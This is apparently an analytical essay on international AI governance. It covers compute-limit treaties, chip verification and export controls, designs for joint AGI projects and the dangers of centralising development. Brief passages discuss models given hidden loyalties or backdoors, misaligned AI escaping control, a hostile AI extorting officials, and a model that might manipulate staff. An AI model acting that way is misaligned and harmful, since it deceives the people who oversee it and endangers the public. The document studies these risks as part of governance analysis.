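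Registration would let the authority know where the chips are, but it would still have to learn what they do. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors would compare the declarations with each site's power use, heat and network traffic. If an operator declared a cluster idle while it drew full power, inspectors would have grounds for a visit. They can't reliably distinguish training a new model from running an old one by power use alone, since both can keep chips busy. Inspectors could also rerun some declared work to see whether it gave the same result. Where no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off.

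Once somebody breaks the rules, the authority can order a pause. If a state ignored the order, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. They would need time to do this, so the draft calls for concentrating chips in known places, where they would be easier to watch and disable.

### How a limit loses its force

Sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, so the draft's limits can look absurdly low. The main argument for them is that training becomes more efficient.

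Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, a figure between the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4. If efficiency improves by a factor of r every year, the same capability will take 10²⁶/rᵗ FLOP after t years. At r = 3, the requirement falls by a factor of nine in two years, so a compute limit would have to drop to about 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP to still exclude the capability.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit needed after two years (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to do that much | Time until a fixed limit of 10²⁴ fails |
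|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1×10²⁵ | 22 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8×10²⁴ | 5.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 3.9×10²³ | 9 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 2.8×10²² | 20 days | 1.1 years |

The rate of 3 is the historical trend that Scher and colleagues take from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. The higher rates are assumptions that show how much the results depend on the rate of progress, which is not well known. At 60 times a year, a cluster too small to require registration could produce the capability in under three weeks by the end of the second year.

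It's hard to give much more than a range for the yearly gain in efficiency, because developers differ in efficiency at any given moment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek released its model only three months after Anthropic did, but Epoch AI estimates that it took an eighth of the compute. Treating that difference as three months of general progress would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of thousands each year, which is plainly wrong. Some of the difference may come from different methods, distillation or errors in the estimates.

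The example also treats capability as a single quantity and assumes steady progress, but a discovery like the transformer can bring two years of progress at once. It ignores the compute that a model uses while answering. Many recent models do better when they reason for longer, so a developer could partly make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the model answers.

Even the slowest rate is a problem for a treaty meant to last decades. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. They would forbid work on more efficient general-purpose training, on better AI chips and on ways of spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, while allowing applications such as medical diagnosis. This part of the plan seems both the most necessary and the hardest to enforce, because people can think of better algorithms without the electricity or buildings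 that inspectors could look for. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and they would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

### Which checks already work

Governments could find the largest data centres with existing methods. Scher and colleagues say that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably locate those with around 10,000. Sales records and compulsory reporting would help governments find smaller ones.

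On-site monitoring is also established practice in other industries. The IAEA has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and the American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial power plant. Inspectors at data centres would need different expertise. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

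Remote monitoring is still mostly at the design stage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes combining firmware updates with better chip security so that chips could run models but not train them. Scher and colleagues warn that current chips probably have security holes that would let owners bypass such controls. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret. Refitting chips already in use might take another year or two.

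Checking what a finished model does is harder still. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. METR's finding at Anthropic puts that assumption in doubt. If today's models can do useful AI research, confirming that a data centre was only running old models would not show that it was harmless. The draft acknowledges uncertainty about how difficult this kind of monitoring would be.

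### Export controls as a partial test

The nearest existing practice is American chip export controls, which have a narrower purpose than the MIRI draft. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep a lead, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The controls do not limit what American companies train.

Companies that could not buy chips because of sales controls could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI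 computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs export controls, responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other listed countries. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

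The set amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 has 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, roughly 47 times the cluster size at which the MIRI draft would require registration. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, that many H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level the draft bans, in about 15 days. The threshold is reasonable for slowing China's largest projects, but it would be far too loose for a treaty meant to stop 10²⁴ FLOP training runs.

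Enforcement depends heavily on exporters' records. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects exporters to record how a foreign data centre checks who its customers are and who owns them. The agency's legal authority is also open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and that it had supported a bill to extend its powers.

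Chips also appear to have leaked through the controls. Since 2024, American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singh also reports a social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that four Chinese developers built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. A social media post is weak evidence by itself.

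Governments are moving slowly towards a register of AI chips. A bill in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track them, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. The new BIS rule, however, formally removes an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 as part of a wider rule that BIS never enforced.

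### Hidden sites, surveillance and states that refuse

A government that signed the treaty could still hide chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a site with 1,000 H100s, and they think finding one with fewer than 100 might be difficult. A hidden site with 1,000 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days but would need 16 years to match Grok 4's estimated compute. At current efficiency, then, hidden sites could break the draft's limit well before they could match today's frontier models. Scher and colleagues propose combining intelligence with short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. That might deter a company, but they concede that registration may not give enough assurance against a state that undermines the search for its own chips.

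A government could use the same powers to watch its citizens, and Scher and colleagues accept that authorities could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They answer that superintelligence built on the present course might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This reply works only for readers who think superintelligence is likely and close. Everyone else would have to accept a definite loss of freedom to prevent a speculative one. Surveillance would also have to grow as efficiency improved, until ordinary home computers were powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and say it would be wrong to try.

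Harm to ordinary computing looks manageable at first. Few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and inspectors can tell these chips from the ones in phones by their memory and specialised circuits. People could keep using existing models, and the authority could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. The burden would fall on companies and universities with medium-sized clusters, which would have to move their chips or accept monitoring. It would also fall, by design, on anyone hoping for a better general-purpose model.

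States that refuse to join pose the most serious problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, while a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Their plan therefore offers chips to states that join and denies them to everyone else. This could work against countries that need to import chips, but it gives much less leverage over the United States and China, which would lead the agreement and could each wreck it by leaving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that shared export controls are similarly hard to make robust against a member that later changes its mind.

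In the July 2026 version of the draft, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still write that the political will to adopt the plan does not exist. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warn that delay could make it less effective as AI improves and chips spread to more places.

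## How a joint project would be owned and run

Even if governments could keep other developers out, they would still have to decide who owned the remaining one, who voted on its decisions and who could stop it. The "Demis plan" that Altman described to OpenAI's staff leaves most of this open. Several researchers have proposed detailed designs, which differ mainly because the researchers have different aims. Some want to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI, others want to spread AI's benefits, and one group wants above all to give Europe an AI industry.

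### From a world monopoly to a European laboratory

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest design. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a compute threshold, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for versions they could prove safe. They would build something stronger only once they had a proof, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The consortium would first share scientific results, such as medical discoveries, with every state that signed the treaty, and later share general-purpose systems and the profits from them.

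MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments on machines cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) cites biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a similar precedent for its own proposal.

Hausenloy and colleagues don't try to show that states would accept a moratorium, and they admit that their design has drawbacks. A single laboratory might find fewer ideas than many independent ones, so they also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure. They also worry that safety research could leak. For instance, a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model might make the largest models much stronger. They suggest that many states could join the moratorium while few took part in the most advanced research.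 Most members would then give up frontier AI in return for benefits that others controlled.

Ho and colleagues split the work between two bodies, neither of which needs a monopoly. The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops advanced models and helps poorer countries use them, much as Gavi helps those countries get vaccines. But a model that helps with medical research might also help someone make a weapon, so the Collaborative could not share its best models freely. Many of the countries it hoped to serve also lack the computing power and trained staff to benefit. The AI Safety Project, the CERN-style research effort mentioned earlier, would study models but leave companies to build them.

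In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, calls for a larger project, a civilian "CERN for AI" that would eventually lead the world in AI. A small group of countries and companies would first build highly secure chips and data centres. They would then pool their safety research, test one another's models and agree on rules for building stronger ones. After that, they would combine their computing power and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability, and finally distribute it, mostly in weaker versions. The order matters because a project that pooled its best methods before it was secure might lose them all in a single theft.

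Brundage wants to centralize the technology but distribute power over it. Higher-stakes decisions would need wider agreement. He also suggests choosing some decision-makers at random, since a country with a secret project could otherwise use its vote to slow the joint one.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution that would build trustworthy AI and make Europe less dependent on foreign companies. EU and other European Economic Area states would found it with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could later become partial members, without votes or access to the most sensitive work. A board of political representatives would approve major decisions to scale up or release a model, with votes partly weighted by each country's investment. An executive director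 would run everything else.

This institution would leave the race in place and add another competitor, though its designers hope it would set an example on safety. They estimate its cost at €30–35 billion over three years, and they report that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone. They rightly argue that DeepSeek showed that a developer with less money can still do well. But DeepSeek had been following the leaders, and they want Europe to be a leader.

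### Two designs led by the United States

Forethought calls its design "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest money, share the profits and agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission. A non-member that respected this limit and did not attack members would count as "in good standing" and would receive access to some models, part of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

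The limit is a thousand times higher than the one suggested for MAGIC, and about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Forethought would keep the project ahead by other means, mainly by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The note's author concedes that this would speed up AI development, but accepts that in exchange for a lead long enough to allow pauses later. Starting by speeding up may seem strange to readers who support a joint project because they think AI is moving too fast. Brundage also expects progress to speed up once members pool their computing power.

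Taiwan is not among the founders, despite its importance to the chip supply, because its absence might make China more willing to join. Both could invest later. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, says its author has grown more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to keep AI aligned with human intentions.

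The US government might instead run a project alone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether it should, but proposes seven features that would make such a project less dangerous:

1. Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list.
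2. Pause protocols say when development must stop and who can stop it.
3. A civilian board of technical experts approves or refuses major steps, with legal authority from Congress.
4. Internal auditors check the safety work, while a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as the theft of model weights.
6. A verification project develops ways to check compliance with future international agreements.
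7. A plan for automated research limits what AI may do to speed up the project's own work.

Under the pause protocols, any technical employee could stop a training run by asking a designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume. It would also have to approve, by a supermajority, training the model, using it internally and giving it new permissions. The President could order a halt at any time.

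Hastings-Woodhouse borrows part of this from Toyota, where anyone on a production line can stop it. She recognises that a saboteur could misuse this power, but thinks requiring senior approval would limit the damage. But everyone who could stop this project would work for a single government or owe their appointment to it.

The table compares the five designs that say most about how a project would run.

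| Design | Members | Who votes | Who holds the weights | May others develop? | Who benefits | Who can halt a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | Member states | The consortium, at a secure site | Not above 10²⁴ FLOP | All signatories | The consortium, if it cannot prove safety |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | A growing group of states and companies | Depends on the decision | The project, which later spreads weaker versions | Yes, at least at first | Everyone, in principle | The project, under agreed safety rules |
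| European CERN for AI | European states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | States, partly by investment | The institution, with tiered access | Yes | Members and European industry | The states' board, by refusing to scale up |
| Forethought's coalition | Nine founders, then other investors | States, by share of equity | The founders, each with a part | Not above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission | Investors and countries in good standing | The US by vote, any founder by kill switch |
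| US government project | The United States | A board of experts | The project, in isolated data centres | Possibly not | The government decides | Staff briefly, then the board or the President |

### One decision, vote by vote

Under Forethought's proposal, votes would be allocated according to equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages.

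Suppose the project must decide whether to begin a training run that complies with its safety policy. The draft treaty does not list this as a major decision, so more than half of the votes would be enough. The United States could approve or refuse the run alone.

Deploying the finished model is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. The next table assumes that countries buy all the shares for sale, that every share carries a vote, and that the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes of just under 2%.

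| Who votes yes | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Training run | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| The US and five founders | 61% | 6 | Passes | Fails |
| The US, five founders and all countries in good standing | 71% | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| The US and every non-founder | 85% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
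| Everyone except the US | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |

The United States can block any decision. Any four of the other founders can also block deployment, even if together they hold as little as 7.5% of the votes, because the remaining five founders would not be enough to approve it. Countries that join later have much less power. Together they hold 33% of the votes, just short of the third needed to block a decision, so even if China bought every share on offer, it could not stop the founders from deploying a model.

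Assuming that every share carries a vote favors America's partners, because Forethought also lets companies buy shares but gives them no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5% of the votes. It would also hold 67.5% at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%. The United States could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, just as it could a simple majority, and would need only the support of five other founders. Forethought's draft treaty omits the requirement for five founders, so under its text the United States might be able to deploy a model over the objections of every other member.

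Forethought doesn't rely on votes alone. It would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six had to cooperate to read them. The method it suggests is Shamir's secret sharing. The project hides a key K in a formula with five random numbers,

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

and gives the first founder f(1), the second f(2), and so on. (The real calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.) Any six values determine the formula and so reveal K, which is f(0). Five values fit every possible K equally well and therefore reveal nothing about it.

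This would protect a stored model well, but chips must be able to read a model while they train or run it. Half of those chips would be in the United States, which could try to copy the weights then. Some chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except in a small protected area, but Brundage notes that a full-sized model does not fit inside that area.

Founders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, so New Zealand could apparently stop a training run that the United States had voted to continue. Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse this. Its fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. An American government that broke the agreement would then keep all of its own chips.

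### What CERN, Intelsat and the Baruch Plan pooled

CERN's founders agreed fairly easily because they had little to give up. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, European states created CERN in 1954 to rebuild their science after the war. They pooled money and expertise to build machines that none could afford alone. Each member state has one vote however much it pays, and the council decides by simple majority.

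Particle physics had no large companies with billions of dollars at stake in its results, but a CERN for AI that studied safety would need models, training data and engineering knowledge that belong to commercial developers. Chatham House warns that such a project would learn of the developers' discoveries late. Governments could build the computing facilities faster than CERN's largest accelerator, which took a decade, because they can add chips in modules. But it seems less likely that the United States would accept one vote out of dozens on a technology it leads.

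Intelsat is a closer match, since communications satellites had both commercial and strategic value. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members contributed capital, paid for the service, and received a return on their investment and free access to the inventions. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

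The United States could have done this alone. It chose to work with partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise create a private monopoly serving only rich countries. European governments considered building a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained for the best terms they could get.

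Those terms gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at first and never less than 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% together, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%, which those three allies could provide. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

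Governments signed the agreement in August 1964, two years after the American law that led to it. They moved this quickly partly by calling the agreement temporary. The permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's control of management. American negotiators had expected their technological lead to shrink, so they accepted less influence later in exchange for control early on. Forethought borrows the idea of a temporary treaty and would replace its own within five years of AGI, or by 2045 at the latest. But a country that controlled AGI might see its lead grow, and would then have little reason to accept a smaller share. The Intelsat study recognises this possibility but offers no solution.

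America's allies would have an advantage they lacked in 1964, when the United States could build satellites without foreign technology. For AGI, it needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips. Forethought suggests that other countries form a coalition before they negotiate and, if necessary, threaten to withhold such supplies. It also expects America to want foreign money and talent. But AGI would have much greater military value than communications satellites, which makes sharing it harder.

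The Baruch Plan shows that a joint project can fail if the main rival has to join and rejects the terms. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the US government, argued that inspectors alone could not stop states from turning civilian nuclear plants to military use. It therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch, who presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no great power could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and would not surrender its veto.

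Brundage accepts that a joint AI project might fail in the same way, but he points to two differences. Governments created nuclear weapons, whereas companies created frontier AI, so the negotiations would start with different people and ways of thinking. The supply of advanced chips is also more concentrated than that of nuclear weapons, which even North Korea built cheaply.

Neither difference solves the problem of who must make concessions first. Forethought proposes that China stop training its largest models now, while the United States keeps a majority of the votes until some later renegotiation. The Soviet government rejected a similar sequence, and it's hard to see why the Chinese government would trust this one more.

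### Bringing in the companies that already exist

None of these precedents involved taking over a mature private industry. When the United States set up Intelsat, AT&T had planned a satellite network but not built one, and the government controlled every rocket that could have launched it. By contrast, private companies already own the frontier AI models and almost all the chips that run them.

Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and the project would own the resulting models. Staff could stay where they were. A company that didn't win a contract could keep its business but would need permission for its largest training runs, and the draft treaty offers it no compensation. Its investors could buy non-voting shares in the project. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public as planned, each will have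 more shareholders to persuade before it can agree to these terms.

A government could also use the law to force companies to cooperate. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the President control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. If the government directed enough chips to its own project, it might end private frontier training without nationalising any company. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

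Brundage prefers companies to join gradually. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, the first might then raise its share to 3%, and so on. They could also sign a contract that took effect only once enough companies had signed, so that none risked going first. An early stage might be a shared site where the government supplied power and guards while each company kept its own chips.

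He thinks companies might agree in order to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation, to win government business, or because their leaders believed in the project. Like the coordination Amodei proposed, this would probably need an antitrust exemption.

Small steps work best when each side can withdraw if the other cheats. A company can easily withdraw 1% of its chips, but its rivals will keep any training method they have learned. Brundage would share different methods with different groups of staff, partly to limit what a defector could take away. This would help, though he worries that dividing knowledge too much might stop outsiders from trusting the project. At some point each company would still have to give up its ability to compete, and the earlier steps would not have tested whether it was willing to.

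Staff can refuse to take part more easily than companies can. Forethought expects some of the best American researchers to be reluctant to work for a purely national project and hopes that foreign partners would reassure them. Recruitment might be harder for MAGIC, since it would forbid its scientists to do similar work after they left. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that existing law might not protect employees and contractors on a government project who raised safety concerns, so she wants Congress to extend it.

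Brundage describes existing data centres as either large but poorly secured or secure but too small, so the project would have to build its own or refit those that companies have. Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, where much of it would have to be new. It expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Governments may struggle to put that much money into a single project, so Forethought would like them to start soon, before joining the frontier becomes too expensive even for them.

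## The dangers of putting one organisation in charge

If a joint project found the money, recruited the companies and kept everyone else out, it would control a technology that nobody else had. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines whether that would be wise. They use "western" to mean mostly American. They count development as centralised only if a single project does the initial training of frontier models, so it would not be centralised if a regulator licensed several companies' training runs.

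Davidson and Hadshar compare one project with several on how hard developers race, how concentrated power becomes, and how secure the model weights are. They expect a single project to reduce racing between western companies and to concentrate power. They can't tell whether it would worsen the race with China or make theft less likely. Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely, but argue more firmly that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

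Their conclusion depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) below 10%. One commenter objected that it hardly matters who owns the project if the AI escapes everyone's control. Someone who thinks such an escape is likely might accept a dangerous concentration of human power as the lesser evil. They replied to the commenter that even then the case for centralising is unclear, because it could worsen the race with China.

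Researchers at the same organisation can disagree about centralisation. One Forethought researcher tentatively considers their own design for an international project the best feasible option, but lists concentration of power among their main hesitations.

### Leaders or a host state could seize power

People who want to take over a country usually need soldiers, police and officials to obey them. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work. Whoever controlled enough of it would need far fewer people to obey them.

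Davidson and Hadshar explain why a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power. No rival would have similarly powerful AI to resist with, and the project would have no commercial reason to sell its best model, so its leaders could keep it for themselves. They might also give the model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden bias towards a small group's interests. The model might then give officials subtly slanted advice, for example, or contain a backdoor. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect this. Davidson and Hadshar concede that competition can also help a plotter, because a chief executive in a close race has an excuse to skip the checks that would expose a secret loyalty.

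The state that hosts the project is a danger too. A government can work closely with one developer more easily than with five, and there is only one President. The closer they work together, the less each can restrain the other. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case in which the first project to build superintelligence quickly automates over 99% of the economy, raises an army and disarms every other power without bloodshed. The paper calls this scenario speculative, and the scenario depends on progress becoming extremely fast.

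Some people would object to one organisation being in charge even if its leaders behaved well, because everyone else would still depend on their permission. Most people behave decently partly because they need other people's cooperation, and leaders who no longer needed it would have less reason to behave well. The job would also attract people who want power. Having several projects reduces these problems, though the projects could still collude.

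Supporters can reply that a founding law could limit the project, for example by restricting its income and forbidding it to buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Davidson and Hadshar go further and suggest letting it do only pre-training (the initial training that gives a model most of its abilities) and safety tests. A comment under their essay proposes that more than five companies adapt the finished models, build products and compete to sell them, while only the project could increase the computing power used in pre-training. This would end the race within the West to train bigger models without giving one organisation control over how everybody uses AI.

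The proposal has a large gap, however, because the project could still do the further training needed to make AI research agents for its own work. A plotter would want these agents if AI can improve itself, and the project would have them before any company did. The comment says more work is needed to see whether anyone could robustly limit the project's power. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar point about every rule of this kind. Unlike a company that loses customers to a rival when it stops selling good products, a monopoly can break its charter and lose nothing unless somebody can still punish it.

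### A mistake could go unnoticed

Even with good intentions, a single project might misjudge a model. Competitors have the expertise and a motive to expose one another's mistakes, but if there were only one project, most people able to check a difficult safety argument might work for the organisation that made it. One commenter expects that fewer than 500 people could verify a technical proof that one family of AI systems was safe and another was not.

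The internal auditors and separate risk team that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could help, but they would have the same employer as the people they check and would probably share many of their assumptions. A project could recreate some competition by giving separate teams the same problem, but it would have to keep choosing to fund the duplicate work.

Although several projects seem better at finding mistakes, a single project seems better at acting on them, provided that its leaders listen. It could stop and investigate without a competitor overtaking it, and critics would have fewer people to persuade.

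### Are fewer projects safer?

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay argues for fewer projects by comparing each attempt at AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls are safe AI systems and others are dangerous ones. If one dangerous ball is enough for disaster, the world should draw as few balls as possible.

Suppose each of n projects has a chance p of producing a dangerous AI, and that the projects succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one fails is

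1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each project has a 10% chance of failing, the risk that at least one fails is 10% with one project and 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five independent ones. If the projects are perfectly correlated, they all fail or all succeed together, so the risk stays at 10% however many there are.

Suppose instead that one safe AI is enough to protect everybody. Disaster then happens only if every project fails, which has a probability of pⁿ. For five independent projects, that is one in 100,000.

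| Projects | One failure is enough | One success is enough | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 10% |

So the same numbers can support either side, depending on whether a safe AI can contain a dangerous one. Suppose d is the probability that the successful projects prevent a disaster when others fail. With two projects, the risk is 1% (both fail) plus 18% × (1 − d) (only one fails), which equals the single project's 10% when d is 50%. With five projects, d has to be about 76% to match that 10%. Extra projects therefore reduce the risk only if the safe AIs are quite reliable at containing dangerous ones, and the required reliability rises with the number of projects.

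The commenter doubts that they would be. People die easily, and a hostile AI could extort someone in power by threatening their family. An aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one might not be able to do much about this without controlling who else could build AI.

Davidson answers that one responsible developer could change what all the others do. It might find a safety method that works for very capable models, produce strong experimental evidence that standard training makes AI seek power, or prove that careful development can be profitable. The critic thinks that, if these happened, they would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, but doubts that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

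Davidson thinks one good project can do more than one bad one at current capabilities and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit the earlier stage, because one company's failure helped prompt a call for the whole industry to slow down, whereas nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone. In a later reply, Davidson still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

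The calculation leaves out correlation between projects and changes in the risk of each one. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so their failures are probably correlated to some degree, which brings every figure closer to 10%. Regulation that cut each project's risk to 2.1% would make five independent projects together as safe as the single one, while racing could push each project's risk well above 10%. The critic suspects that regulation that strict would amount to centralisation. Davidson and Hadshar disagree, because a regulator that approves training runs doesn't own the resulting AI.

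### It could be slow or badly managed

Pooling everyone's chips should speed up development, but good research also depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to find faults in a training run. One commenter argues that a single project would probably make these decisions worse than the best of several competing companies. With no competitors to lose ground to, a badly run monopoly might carry on for years.

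Commenters also debate a precedent, nuclear fusion, which had many small research projects in the 1960s. According to one commenter, supporters of one large machine, the tokamak, then won most of the government funding for about half a century, and progress became very slow. Another replies that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics, so centralisation was more likely a result of the difficulty than its cause. A third points out that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs, many of them from the 1960s, which suggests that the field neglected some promising ideas. None of this settles how much centralisation slowed fusion. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, isn't a very useful precedent either, since hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it.

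Davidson is wary of treating slowness as an advantage, as readers who think AI is moving too fast might, because bureaucracy would slow safety work along with everything else. Forethought also warns that incompetence could lead to an AI takeover. Researchers can use a deliberate pause to study a dangerous model, but delays in purchasing equipment would hold up that work.

### It could provoke a faster race with China

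A merger that sped up American development might give the US a long enough lead to pause later. Davidson and Hadshar take this argument seriously but think China would probably speed up too.

Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If a merger cut the American time to 20 months and China did not respond, the lead would grow from six months to ten. If China also centralised and cut its time to 26 months, the lead would be six months again, but everybody would have four months less to prepare. If China cut its time to 24 months, the lead would shrink to four. These numbers are invented, but they show how a project could speed up American development and still leave America with less time to pause.

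China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. If American leaders had justified the project to voters as a way to beat China, they might find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

One reply is that China would react to what American AI could do, regardless of who had built it. But the authors believe that the merger itself would give Chinese leaders more reason to think that AGI was decisive and that America meant to dominate, because the US government would be putting all its resources into AGI. A project founded mainly for safety might seem less threatening, but they consider that less likely.

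Including China would address the problem directly. The paper argues that the case for combining American and Chinese projects is stronger than the case for combining American companies, because the US government can restrain American companies by law but not Chinese ones. It also considers it very unlikely that both countries would agree.

### It would be the most valuable target for spies

A single project would have only one set of systems to protect and more money to do it. In one commenter's invented example, spies have a 50% chance of stealing a model from a central project and a 33% chance of stealing one from each of three companies, which gives them a 70% chance (1 − 0.67³) of succeeding against at least one company. The companies would match the central project only if each could keep its own risk to about 21%.

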